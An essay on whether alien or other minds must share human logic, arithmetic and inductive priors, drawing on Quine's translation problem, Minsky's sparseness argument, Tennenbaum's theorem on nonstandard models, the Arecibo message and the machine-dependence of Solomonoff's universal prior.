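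A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she needs to ask "Gavagai?" on different occasions and recognise the answers. She has heard people reply "Evet" and "Yok" but doesn't know which means yes. So she repeats people's statements back to them, and if they usually respond with "Evet", that is probably the word for yes. Eventually she establishes that they say yes to "Gavagai?" when English speakers would say yes to "Rabbit?"

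She still doesn't know whether the word applies to rabbits, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of a rabbit. Whenever she points at a rabbit, she also points at a stage and at some parts. She could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes would suggest that "gavagai" means a whole rabbit, but only if she has correctly translated the words for "is the same as". A rival linguist could translate those words as "belongs to the same animal as" and take "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part, which would fit a yes equally well.

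Quine's general claim is that several translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible with one another. He thinks no possible observation of the speakers would show that one manual was right and the others wrong. This goes further than Juba and Sudan's example of the faulty dictionary, because something outside the conversation might expose the dictionary's errors.

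Quine was more confident about simple logical words. A native expression means "not" if adding it turns short sentences people accept into ones they reject, and vice versa. An expression means "and" if people accept a sentence formed by joining two short ones with it exactly when they accept both parts. He specified short sentences because long ones can confuse anyone.

Suppose a traveller reports that these people accept sentences of the form "p and not p". By Quine's tests, the traveller must have mistranslated something, because words used that way would not mean "and" and "not". Quine writes of the supposedly illogical natives that "better translation imposes our logic upon them". We treat English speakers the same way. If someone answers "yes and no" to a question, we assume they understand the question in two senses.

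Anthropologists faced this choice in practice. Lucien Lévy-Bruhl proposed that some peoples had a "prelogical mentality", but eventually abandoned the idea. Quine notes that Bronisław Malinowski avoided attributing contradictions to the islanders he studied by translating the same term differently in different places, and that Edmund Leach protested. In *The Logical Alien*, a review of the volume of replies to Conant, Wannberg complains that the volume's contributors never test their ideas on real cases, such as scientific revolutions, clashes between cultures or the delusions of psychiatric patients.

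Malinowski's practice also exposes a difficulty for the whole view. If translators may always change a translation to remove a contradiction, nothing a people said could show that they reasoned differently from us. Our finding that every people we can translate shares our logic would then result partly from how we translate. Quine acknowledges that his policy would beg the question of prelogical thinking "if there were a question to beg".

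His tests also cover only a small part of logic. They can identify words for "not", "and" and "or", but not words for "all" and "some", because whether "all gavagai are timid" is true depends on what a gavagai is. The proof that there are infinitely many primes needs words for "all" and "some". We might therefore identify every "and" and "not" in the proof sent by radio and still not know what it was about.

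### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may contain things we could never conceive of. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, sets out the argument and a reply to it. Nagel asks us to imagine people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives and who can't understand many truths that we can. Other beings might be as far above us as we are above them, and might know truths that we could never grasp. We could say only that such truths exist. Nagel accused Davidson of idealism, by which he meant the belief that whatever exists must be conceivable to us.

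Edward thinks the charge fails. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. The adults explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows every word of the explanation but will never be able to follow it, even when they demonstrate it on the board. So a statement can be in our language and still be beyond our understanding. Davidson could accept that superior beings know things we can't understand and still hold that someone could translate all of it into English.

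This defends Davidson against the charge of idealism, but it doesn't make communication easier. Even if the proof sent by radio were translated perfectly, every human reader might be left in the child's position.

Nagel's example counts less against the view that all thinkers share our logic. Nine-year-olds use "if" and "not" much as adults do, and they don't reason by laws that contradict ours, but they lack some concepts or can't keep track of enough steps. Beings as far above us as Nagel imagines could use the same basic logic and do more with it.

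The comparison suggests that one mind might understand another without being understood in return. An adult can often work out what a child thinks when the child can't work out what the adult thinks. Superior beings might likewise interpret us easily while we found nothing in their behaviour that we could translate. Davidson sets such asymmetries aside, but they matter here because these beings would fail our test for having thoughts even though they could think better than we do.

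### A powerful system that fails the test

These arguments may show only that we would not call aliens minds unless they shared our logic. Davidson's argument concerns what we could recognise as a mind. It applies to all minds only if we could recognise anything that thinks, and the possibility of one-way understanding makes that doubtful. Davidson admits that it would be unsatisfactory simply to declare that behaviour we can't translate is not speech.

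Frege's argument, as Conant presents it, establishes a little more because it concerns what a belief is. Believing that the berries are poisonous means at least ruling out that they are safe. If an animal's internal state ruled out nothing, the animal could not use it to decide whether to eat. Anything with beliefs that guide its actions must therefore respect the law of non-contradiction to some extent. But it need not notice every contradiction among its beliefs, accept excluded middle or combine its beliefs as we would. If we refuse to call such a creature a mind because it reasons badly, we are only deciding how to use the word "mind".

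Suppose a fleet of machines enters the solar system and begins moving asteroids. It sends signals, but the best available translation is full of contradictions. Frege would call this madness, and some of his followers would say that the fleet does not think. Neither description would help predict where the next asteroid will go or make the fleet less dangerous.

Quine's advice about translation would be more useful. He argues that once the people we are translating seem silly beyond a certain point, it is more likely that we have translated them badly than that they are really silly. That applies strongly to the fleet, because it could hardly steer asteroids without tracking them accurately. Translators should therefore doubt their translation before they doubt the fleet's logic, and start again with signals that regularly accompany particular manoeuvres.

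They might still fail, because the fleet might work without anything like beliefs, as Minsky's coral animals do, or because we might be unable to understand its thoughts. In either case, people could record its movements and look for regularities in them, as they do with comets, without deciding whether it thinks.

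## The view that every intelligence finds the same simple ideas

Minsky thinks that intelligences with separate origins will arrive at some of the same ideas, because any mind is shaped by the problems it learns to solve, and some of those problems are the same everywhere. For example, a fleet that steers asteroids has to manage distance, time and fuel, whether or not we can translate its signals. Minsky claims this only of minds that evolve, so Yudkowsky's dissenting minds do not refute him. If he is right, separately evolved minds share a few laws of logic and also some things to talk about, such as numbers, objects, causes and goals.

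### Limited resources

Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. Minsky's economics argument is that to use these well, a mind needs symbols for objects, causes and goals, and a way to remember procedures that have worked.

If an animal's surroundings have 50 features at any moment, there are 2^50 subsets of those features, or about a quadrillion. An animal that remembered each scene as a whole would almost never meet the same scene twice, so it could rarely use what it had learned. If it divides scenes into objects, it can recognise a familiar bush beside an unfamiliar rock. It also needs to know which features its own actions can change, which is why Minsky expects aliens to think in terms of causes.

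Minsky adds that an intelligent being must be able to treat a description as part of another description, as a sentence can contain a clause. It can then think about its own thoughts with the same mental machinery it uses for other thoughts. He believes that a being without this ability might have excellent fixed skills but could not have general intelligence.

Minsky sees the same habits in grammar. English speakers say "it soon will start to rain", as if somebody were responsible for the rain. A critic he invents for the essay objects that he might as well predict that aliens will speak English. The critic has a point, because even some human languages do without the "it". Italians just say "piove". The argument from limited resources does not depend on grammar, but it is less specific than Minsky's list of symbols. It gives us reason to expect that aliens divide up the world in some efficient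 way, but different divisions might be efficient for a different body.

### Machines that count

Minsky's other argument is the sparseness principle: if fairly simple processes produce two similar things, those things will probably be identical. He based it partly on an attempt to explore all possible computer programs by writing out Turing machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules.

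Nobody can take such a search very far, because the number of machines grows too quickly. In one common version of Turing's format, there are 64 machines with one working state, 20,736 with two and 16,777,216 with three. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow looked at the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, which was to repeatedly make a string of symbols one symbol longer.

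Two rules are enough for a machine of this kind. If the scanned square holds a stroke, the machine leaves it and moves right. If the square is blank, it prints a stroke and moves right. Starting at the left end of a row of three strokes, the machine passes over them and then adds one stroke at a time, making the row four strokes long, then five, then six and so on.

Minsky calls these A-machines and regards them as the seeds of arithmetic. He expects machines that count in a similar but not identical way to be much more complicated, so a growing mind would find many A-machines first. There are few simple sets of rules, he argues, but each can have an enormous number of consequences. If we change one consequence of a simple system, we should therefore not expect another simple set of rules to produce exactly the altered system.

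This is weak evidence for a claim about alien minds. The machines came first because they were short in Turing's format, and a different format could change the order. Lengthening a string is also much simpler than adding, multiplying or proving anything. And something can contain a counting process without having any idea of number, as a tree does when it adds a ring each year.

Stephen Wolfram has also explored simple programs, but he emphasises their variety. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he holds that almost any program whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. He is willing to call the weather an alien intelligence on these grounds, though he sees no obvious way to attribute purposes to it. His view is compatible with Minsky's result, since counting machines could come first and a great variety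 of others soon afterwards. But it implies that a universal idea must be useful to evolving minds as well as simple. Counting is useful to anything that has to keep track of food, offspring or rivals.

### Arithmetic without the number 4

Minsky also argues that we cannot change arithmetic slightly. He asks the reader to invent a number system like ours but without 4, so people count 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and so on.

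Counting on two places from 2 takes us to 3 and then 5, so 2 + 2 = 5. That makes 5 even, and 7 and 9 must be even too. Because 5 is now the fourth number, we work out 5 + 5 by counting on four places from 5, through 6, 7 and 8, to 9. The table compares the two systems.

| Ordinary numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System without "4" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

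In the new system, 5 + 5 = 9 is our 4 + 4 = 8 with different labels, so we have removed only a name, not a number. If we instead keep every ordinary sum that doesn't involve 4, we get a contradiction, because 2 + 3 is still 5 but 2 + 2 is also 5, and subtracting 2 from both gives 3 = 2.

Minsky next makes two different numbers equal, say 139 and 145. Subtracting 139 from each gives 0 = 6, so every number equals its remainder after division by 6. In this system 4 + 5 = 3, which is smaller than either 4 or 5. A shepherd using it could not distinguish owning six sheep from owning none, and Minsky calls such systems useless for keeping track of real things.

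But these systems are simple, and people use them every day. Five days after Thursday is Tuesday because we count weekdays in a circle of seven. So Minsky goes too far when he says that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or unthinkably complicated. It is more defensible to say that nothing else as simple as ordinary arithmetic can record how many things there are when we don't know the largest number we will need. Minsky comes close to this narrower claim when he admits that whether two ideas are similar depends on what we want to use them for.

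### Where Minsky expects the argument to fail

Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and says he presents them, for brevity, more firmly than they deserve. He also assumes that the aliens want to cooperate. He accepts that communication may be impossible if they have evolved so far that survival and control of the physical world no longer concern them. Even then, he hopes we might recognise whatever they use to keep track of space and time.

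Minsky also expects sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variants. We cannot tell which of our ideas are simple by how easy they feel. Standing on two feet feels easy, but it depends on complex machinery in the brain, and some aliens might find it astonishing. Even so, Minsky's intuition is that sparseness will support the mathematical and physical lessons in Lincos, a language Hans Freudenthal designed for messages to aliens.

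Minsky also applies the principle to ordinary conversation. Two people might appear to use a word in the same way but mean different things by it. He replies that one meaning will probably be much more complicated than the other, so both people will have formed the simpler one. This is a possible answer to Quine's rival translations of "gavagai", provided that what is simple for us is also simple for the speaker. We can test the idea more precisely with arithmetic, because logicians have found rival meanings for "number" that fit all the usual axioms.

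### Numbers larger than every ordinary number

Even if the radio message starts with the basic laws of arithmetic and we agree with all of them, the senders could still mean something different by "number".

The usual axioms are those of Peano arithmetic. They describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. For example, no number comes before zero, and x + 0 = x. The axioms also include induction: if zero has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory, which means its statements can be about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers. Induction therefore covers only properties that can be expressed in the theory's language.

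A model of the axioms is a collection of objects, with operations on them, that makes all the axioms true. The standard model consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. To get a different one, logicians introduce a new name, c, and add to the axioms an endless list of statements: c is greater than 0, c is greater than 1, and so on. The standard model satisfies any finite selection from this list if c names a large enough number. By the compactness theorem, a set of first-order statements has a model if every finite selection from it does. So Peano arithmetic has a model in which c is greater than every ordinary number.

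A model with such extra numbers is nonstandard. The extra numbers obey all the axioms. For example, c is either even or odd, and c − 1 and 2c are extra numbers too. There is no smallest extra number, because subtracting 1 from any of them leaves another. There are as many countable nonstandard models as there are real numbers, according to *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013). (A model is countable if we can label all its elements with ordinary numbers.)

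Adding more first-order axioms does not help, because the construction works even if we start with every true first-order statement about the ordinary numbers. Senders who had a nonstandard model in mind would accept Euclid's theorem about primes, as we do, but they would take it to mean that there are also primes beyond c.

### Tennenbaum's theorem

In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no countable nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic is computable. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) explains that a model is computable if we can use ordinary numbers as codes for its elements and a program can carry out its arithmetic on the codes. In a countable nonstandard model, no program can do even the addition alone or the multiplication alone.

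The proof relies on the fact that a nonstandard number can store an infinite amount of information. We can record the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions in a number b. The first answer is yes if b is divisible by 2, the second is yes if b is divisible by 3, and so on through the primes. An ordinary number other than zero can record only finitely many yeses because it has finitely many prime factors, but a nonstandard number can be divisible by infinitely many ordinary primes. Every nonstandard model contains some number that records a list of answers no program could produce.

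Suppose a program could add in that model. To find out whether b is divisible by 3, we could search through the elements for a q such that q + q + q equals b, b − 1 or b − 2. The search must eventually succeed, and b is divisible by 3 only if the sum equals b itself. We could do the same for every other ordinary prime, which would give us a program for the list that no program can produce. So no program can add in the model.

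Minsky expected rivals to arithmetic to be much more complicated than the original. This is true of the countable rival models of Peano arithmetic, because no computer program can do addition in them, though a simple one can add ordinary numbers.

### Whether aliens who can add must mean our numbers

This suggests a quick argument that aliens mean the same by "number" as we do. They can add, so their addition is computable. If their numbers also satisfy the Peano axioms, Tennenbaum's theorem rules out every nonstandard model.

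Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, use this argument to explain how humans can talk about the ordinary numbers. They hold that numbers are things we can calculate with, and that if we could not work out sums even in principle, we would not be dealing with numbers. To do arithmetic, a person needs only a method for adding any two numbers, not a theory of infinite sets or a concept of finiteness.

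The obvious objection is that the argument is circular, because mathematicians define a computable function as a function on the ordinary numbers, so we can't use the notion to explain which numbers are the ordinary ones. Halbach and Horsten reply that people also compute in a practical sense, by following instructions for handling symbols. People can follow a procedure for identifying a mushroom without any theory of numbers. Their final proposal is that the things we mean by numbers are themselves written symbols, in any notation that satisfies the Peano axioms and has practical procedures for adding and multiplying. Roman and modern numerals both qualify and have the same structure. To apply Tennenbaum's theorem, they also have to assume that a Turing machine can compute whatever people can compute in practice.

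Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, find the reply inadequate. They imagine a sceptic called Thoralf, who has learned about nonstandard models and wonders how we manage to mean the standard one. A function is computable if a computer can always find its value in a finite number of steps. But Thoralf says we have not explained what "finite number" means. If he interprets "finite" using a nonstandard model, a computation with a nonstandard number of steps counts as finite.

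Button and Smith compare the argument with a more obviously circular one. The standard model is the only model of Peano arithmetic in which each number has finitely many numbers below it. This is true, but nobody would offer it to Thoralf as an explanation, because it uses the word "finitely". They think practical computing doesn't help either. In practice, people can add only fairly small numbers. When we say we could add any two numbers in principle, we mean we could given any finite amount of time, and finiteness is the notion in dispute.

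In *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, Horsten again defends the view that our assertions about numbers and our ability to compute with them together determine which structure we mean. But the argument seems to fail as an answer to Thoralf, for the reason Button and Smith give. They don't regard the simplest form of Thoralf's doubt as a serious problem, because he uses ordinary mathematics to describe the models that are supposed to make ordinary mathematics doubtful.

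The circularity matters much less when we ask about aliens. Thoralf doubts whether we know what we mean by "finite", but someone interpreting a radio message can assume that we do and ask whether the senders mean the same. Button and Smith do not call the argument unsound, and Halbach and Horsten point out that only the observer needs the notion of finiteness. If the senders accept the Peano axioms and have a mechanical method for adding any two of their numbers, we can conclude that their numbers have the same structure as ours.

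We would still have to establish that they have such a method. A message can contain only finitely many sums, and infinitely many rules agree on those. Saul Kripke raised this problem about humans. Nothing in my past calculations seems to rule out that I was following a rule that gives the answer 5 for some very large numbers. Minsky's principle makes ordinary addition the best guess, because addition is much simpler than a rule with a strange exception, but it doesn't prove that the guess is right.

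### Starting from something other than addition

The conclusion also depends on which operations the aliens can carry out. Pakhomov (2022), in *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, constructed a theory that is equivalent to Peano arithmetic but, unlike Peano arithmetic, has a computable nonstandard model. The two are equivalent in that each can define the other's basic terms, so they differ only in which terms they treat as basic.

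Pakhomov started from a theory of finite sets that is equivalent to Peano arithmetic in this sense. He replaced its basic notion, set membership, with a relation S among three things, chosen so that x is a member of y exactly when S(x, y, z) holds for every z. In a certain nonstandard model, a program can check S for any three given elements, but to confirm in this way that x is a member of y, it would have to check infinitely many values of z. Addition, which we can define through membership, remains uncomputable, as Tennenbaum's theorem requires.

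Pakhomov also proved that no such construction is possible for a theory equivalent to the full set of true first-order statements about numbers, and asked how close to that limit one could get. Maia (2026), in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*, answered that we can add to Peano arithmetic all true statements up to any fixed level of complexity and still find an equivalent theory with a computable nonstandard model. A statement's level depends on how many times it switches between "for every number" and "there is a number".

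Aliens might therefore have a theory that we could translate perfectly into Peano arithmetic, and calculate reliably with its basic relation, without meaning our numbers. But they would have no general method for adding. To conclude that aliens mean our numbers, we therefore need to know that they can add or multiply, not just that they can calculate with whatever their own mathematics treats as basic. Nobody has suggested why a species would start from a relation as contrived as S, and sparseness is a reason to think that none would.

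### A different history for prime numbers

Even if all intelligent species have the same numbers, they may not have the same concepts for describing them. Whyte argues this about prime numbers in *Mathematical SETIbacks*, and people have relied on primes in real messages. In 1974 the Arecibo radio observatory sent 1,679 binary characters towards a star cluster. Since 1,679 is the product of the primes 23 and 73, the designers hoped receivers would arrange the characters in 73 rows of 23 and see a picture.

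Whyte's argument depends on what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. A concept has open texture if a case could arise in which its content does not determine whether it applies. Waismann gave the example of a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. Our concept of a cat does not determine whether such a creature is still a cat, so we would have to decide whether to call it one.

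Whyte thinks that "prime number" once had open texture too. Euclid defined a prime as a number "measured by an unit alone", which doesn't settle whether 1 is prime. Mathematicians eventually excluded 1, largely for convenience. With 1 excluded, every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. If 1 were prime, 6 could be written as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and many theorems would need more awkward wording. The modern definition became universal only in the early twentieth century.

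Whether 1 counts as prime makes no difference to the Arecibo message, so Whyte imagines two planets where the concept of a prime developed differently. On one, mathematicians became fascinated early on by pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and kept the word "prime" for members of such pairs. For them 73 is prime, because 71 is its partner, but 23 is not, because neither 21 nor 25 is prime in our sense. On the other planet, people use "prime" for many kinds of indivisible thing in many number systems, and find prime factors everywhere. In one such system, which extends the whole numbers with the square root of −1, 73 is not prime because it equals (8 + 3i)(8 − 3i). Astronomers on either planet might see nothing remarkable about 1,679.

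Whyte claims only that such histories are possible, and the first is somewhat strained. To see that 11 and 13 are special, people have to notice that neither can be divided into smaller equal groups, which is also true of 23. The idea of a number that can't be divided this way is simpler than the idea of a pair of such numbers, so Minsky would expect people to find it first.

The facts about 1,679 are also the same on every planet. Apart from a single line, the only rectangle that 1,679 dots can fill is 23 by 73. Whyte agrees that the people in her first story could factor the number. They would have less reason to try, because they would have a lot of noise to analyse and little time. So a different history could easily cause aliens to overlook a message, but they could still understand the arithmetic once somebody pointed it out.

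A common reply to doubts about shared mathematics is that nobody could build a radio telescope without knowing some. This seems right for geometry and measurement but less convincing for prime numbers, since someone could build a telescope without any interest in them.

### Bodies, senses and alien science

Dunér has a more general reason to doubt that mathematics is universal. He regards it as a product of human cognition, which evolved in a particular kind of body on a particular planet. We experience the world as separate objects in three-dimensional space, and basic mathematics builds on that experience. More advanced mathematics came very late in human history, and only a few cultures developed it independently. Dunér suggests that an alien might find real numbers, which measure continuous quantities such as length, more natural than whole numbers.

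Logic gives this suggestion some support. A theorem of Tarski's implies that a first-order theory whose only basic notions are adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers cannot define "whole number". A species could therefore have a rich theory of continuous quantities that cannot express our arithmetic. But a species that built radio receivers would probably become able to define whole numbers, because radio engineers need a theory of waves. An ideal wave crosses zero at equal intervals, so anyone who can describe the wave can define the whole numbers as its crossing points.

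An ability that evolved in one place can still detect things that aren't specific to that place. Human eyes evolved on Earth, but the stars we see with them exist independently of us. Different eyes would pick out different stars, and different minds might similarly develop different parts of mathematics. Two species might then have little to discuss at first, but neither would have any reason to reject the other's theorems. Dunér himself proposes counting concrete objects together with aliens to find out whether they understand whole numbers.

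The case for divergence is stronger in science, because scientists must also choose what to observe and how to describe it. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, Rescher argues that science always results from an interaction between nature and the inquirer, so the bodies and societies of alien inquirers would affect their science as much as nature does. He concludes that we could not expect to understand their science from our own position, just as we cannot now understand the science of the distant human future.

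Whiteson and Warner (2025), a physicist and a cartoonist, ask whether mathematics and physics are a universal language in their popular book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?*. Whiteson distinguishes two claims that physicists often run together in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*. Newton claimed that the laws that hold on Earth also hold in the heavens, and observations of distant galaxies support him. Carl Sagan and others argued that because the laws hold everywhere, everyone must discover them. Whiteson points out that we have only one scientific tradition to generalise from, so we can't tell whether our physics is the only way to think about the universe or just the only way we can imagine. He doesn't claim to know the answer, and he tells Lee in *Aliens Might Not Do Physics Like We Do and That's a Problem* that he wrote the book to argue both sides.

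The distinction is a good one and applies to Minsky too, since a truth that holds everywhere is not necessarily one that every mind finds. Minsky expects aliens to find arithmetic because it is simple and useful, which is a better reason than its truth. That reason does not extend very well to physics. Quantum theory is neither simple nor obviously helpful to an evolving animal, and humans survived without it until the twentieth century.

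*Do aliens do physics?* (Whiteson, 2026) also considers whether aliens might develop technology without theoretical understanding. Human smiths made good steel for centuries before anyone could explain its chemistry. If aliens could build a radio receiver by similar trial and error, we could not infer from the receiver that they shared our physics. Building one without counting would be harder, because even builders with no theory need to keep track of how many parts they have and how many turns of wire worked last time.

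## The view that a universal prior gives all reasoners a common start

Minsky expected every evolving mind to find the simplest ideas first, but which ideas are simple may depend on the mind. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed a measure of simplicity that seems to depend only on computation. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* dates the basic ideas to his report of November 1960, and Minsky drew attention to them the following April. Solomonoff wanted a completely general theory of learning from experience. If he succeeded, two strangers could start from the same prior and would disagree only when they had seen different evidence.

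### Weighing data by the programs that print it

Solomonoff's universal prior gives a weight to every sequence of 0s and 1s. Imagine writing a program for a universal machine U by tossing a coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance of getting any particular program of n bits is 2^−n. The weight of a sequence x is the chance that a program produced in this way makes the machine print x, whatever it prints afterwards:

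M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p that make U print x

To avoid counting anything twice, the sum leaves out any program that would still print x without its last bit.

A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but a toy machine is enough to show how the sum works.

| Program | What the toy machine prints |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0000 and so on |
| 01 | 1111 and so on |
| 10 | 0101 and so on |
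| 11, then any other bits | those other bits |

Suppose a reasoner has seen 010. Program 10 prints 010 and contributes 1/4, and program 11010 copies out 010 and contributes 1/32, so the weight of 010 is 9/32. The weight of 0101 is 1/4 from program 10 plus 1/64 from program 110101, or 17/64. Dividing 17/64 by 9/32 gives a probability of 17/18 that the next symbol is 1.

Boole noticed that a reasoner who gives every sequence the same probability never learns anything. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff treats programs evenly, rather than sequences, and that this leads to a preference for simple patterns. On the toy machine, a quarter of all 100-bit strings begin with 10, and all of them print 0101 and so on, whereas only one 100-bit string copies out any particular sequence of 98 symbols.

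Rathmanner and Hutter call the universal prior "completely objective". It gives some weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, and nothing in its definition refers to anyone's language, body or history. Aliens who study computation should find the same computable functions as Turing did, whatever notation they use. But the prior is defined relative to a universal machine, U, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

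### How far apart two machines can be

A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. We can measure the difference using Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a sequence x is the length of the shortest program that makes a given machine print x. A million 0s have a low complexity, because a short program can print them by repeating one step. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it.

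On every machine, most sequences are like the coin tosses. There are so few short programs that fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Which sequences have such short programs can depend on the machine.

The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that, for every sequence x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

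The proof is short. Because U is universal, some string of bits q makes U imitate V. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then q followed by p prints x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of q. The same argument works with U and V swapped. The number c is the length of the longer of the two imitation programs, so it is the same for every x.

A matching result holds for the priors. Each program that prints x on V has a counterpart on U that is longer by the length of q, so x has at least 2^−length(q) times as much weight on U as on V. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the result in both directions:

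c × M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C × M_U(x)

Here c and C are positive constants that depend on the two machines but not on x.

Suppose each machine can imitate the other with a 100-bit program, about the size of twelve typed characters. The weights that the two reasoners give a sequence can then differ by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. If one reasoner gives a sequence a weight of one half, the other might give it only 4 × 10^−31. The odds between two sequences depend on both weights, so the reasoners' odds can differ by a factor of up to 2^200. One reasoner might need 200 observations, each favouring one hypothesis by two to one, to reach the odds the other started with.

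This hardly matters for a sequence of a billion symbols, because 100 bits is a tiny fraction of it, but it matters a great deal for a short message from strangers. The Arecibo message had only 1,679 bits, and even simple machines may need a few hundred bits to imitate each other.

### Machines made to order

The constant in the invariance theorem can also be much larger. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example in which s is the result of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine gives s a weight of about 2^−1,000,000. We can alter the machine so that the program 0 prints s, and any program beginning with 1 runs the rest of its bits on the ordinary machine. The altered machine is still universal, since it can do everything the ordinary one can, but it gives s a weight of more than 1/2. The theorem holds for these two machines with a constant of about a million.

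The same trick can make a reasoner expect almost anything. Let the program 0 print ten 0s followed by endless 1s, and let programs beginning with 1 work as before. Suppose the ordinary machine gives ten 0s a weight of 1/4. On the altered machine their weight is 1/2 + 1/8, or 5/8, and the weight of ten 0s followed by a 1 is at least 1/2. After seeing ten 0s, a reasoner who uses this machine therefore gives a probability of at least 4/5 to the next digit being 1. Neth calls machines of this kind "gruesome" in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022).

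If an eleventh 0 arrives, it rules out the added program, and the reasoner then predicts exactly as a user of the ordinary machine would. But we could have added a program that switches to 1s after a thousand 0s, or a billion, and the reasoner would then have to see more than that many 0s to correct the bias.

Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, turns such constructions into general theorems about description languages, which play the same role as universal machines. For any finite set of hypotheses and any ordering of them, some language gives them prior probabilities in that order. The same is true of the hypotheses that still fit after any finite amount of data. For any prediction, some hypothesis fits the data so far and makes that prediction, and some language gives that hypothesis a short description. The proofs require little more than the freedom to choose which short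 strings describe which sequences.

Muhlstein also proves that no language is simplest in itself. Whichever language we take as the standard looks simplest, because every other language needs an extra program to translate it.

These theorems are consistent with the invariance theorem because the choices are made in a different order. If we fix two machines and then collect more and more data, the difference between them matters less and less, but if we fix the data first, we can choose machines whose weights differ by any factor. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a survey of the whole approach, makes this point. The second order is the relevant one for the radio message, because the message is finite and neither side chose the other's habits of thought.

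### Looking for a natural machine

Rathmanner and Hutter regard the made-to-order machines as a "philosophical nuisance". Nobody could build a machine that favours a particular million-bit sequence without already knowing the sequence. They therefore assume a natural machine, on which no arbitrary complicated sequence looks simple. They suggest counting a machine as natural if a short program can imitate it on a reference machine that everyone accepts. They admit that no such reference machine exists, and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular.

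One could also require that each machine can easily imitate the other. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, reply that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. A species that started from a machine we find strange would consider it natural and find ours strange.

Müller tried to do without a reference machine by judging each universal machine by how easily the others can imitate it. His altered machine can imitate the ordinary one if we put a single 1 in front of each program, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the altered one. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general harder to imitate. To test this, Müller defined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine receives one random bit and then behaves like another machine, which is where the walk moves next. The walk can get from the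 altered machine to the ordinary one in a single step, but getting back takes about a million steps, all of which have to be the right ones.

Müller proved that the walk does not settle into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, so such shares cannot be used to measure how natural the machines are. There is an endless chain of universal machines in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can follow the chain forever and never return.

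A deeper obstacle is that if we systematically swap the sequences that the machines print, we get another collection of machines that imitate one another in the same pattern as before, so comparing the machines with one another cannot tell us which collection is the original. Müller interprets the swap as renaming the objects that the sequences describe, and concludes that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will also fail. This is close to Goodman's problem with green and grue, since someone has to decide which property of an emerald to record as 0.

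Physics might give a reason to prefer one reference machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposes using the universe itself, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it. This is attractive here because humans and aliens live in the same universe. But someone still has to decide which emissions count as which message. Özkural imagines a sensor that treats light of certain frequencies as certain symbols, and a different assignment would give different volumes. A mind also couldn't start with this prior, because it would need to know a lot of physics to work out any of the volumes. Özkural reports that Solomonoff once found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. Solomonoff thought that some subjectivity was desirable and necessary.

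Physics could also give evolved minds similar starting points without any of them choosing a machine. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine a vast population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that gives one of 19 answers to each of 19 questions. Each day the creatures face a question, and those that answer wrongly die. If all possible rules are equally common at first, the creatures that survive three days have only a 1 in 19 chance of answering a new question correctly. In nature, however, molecules can form simple computing machines, so rules that simple machinery can carry out would be more common from the beginning. If the correct answers followed a simple pattern, creatures that survived a few questions would then tend to get the next one right. If chemistry works similarly on other planets, alien minds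 may have inherited some of the same bias. This is a better reason to expect agreement than the definition of the universal prior, though it suggests only a rough similarity.

### Falling back on what one already knows

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, for short data, we can choose a machine that predicts any continuation we like. They answer that a reasoner can put everything it already knows in front of the new data and predict how the whole sequence will continue. If that knowledge includes all of human science, the sequence is very long, and the choice of machine should make little difference.

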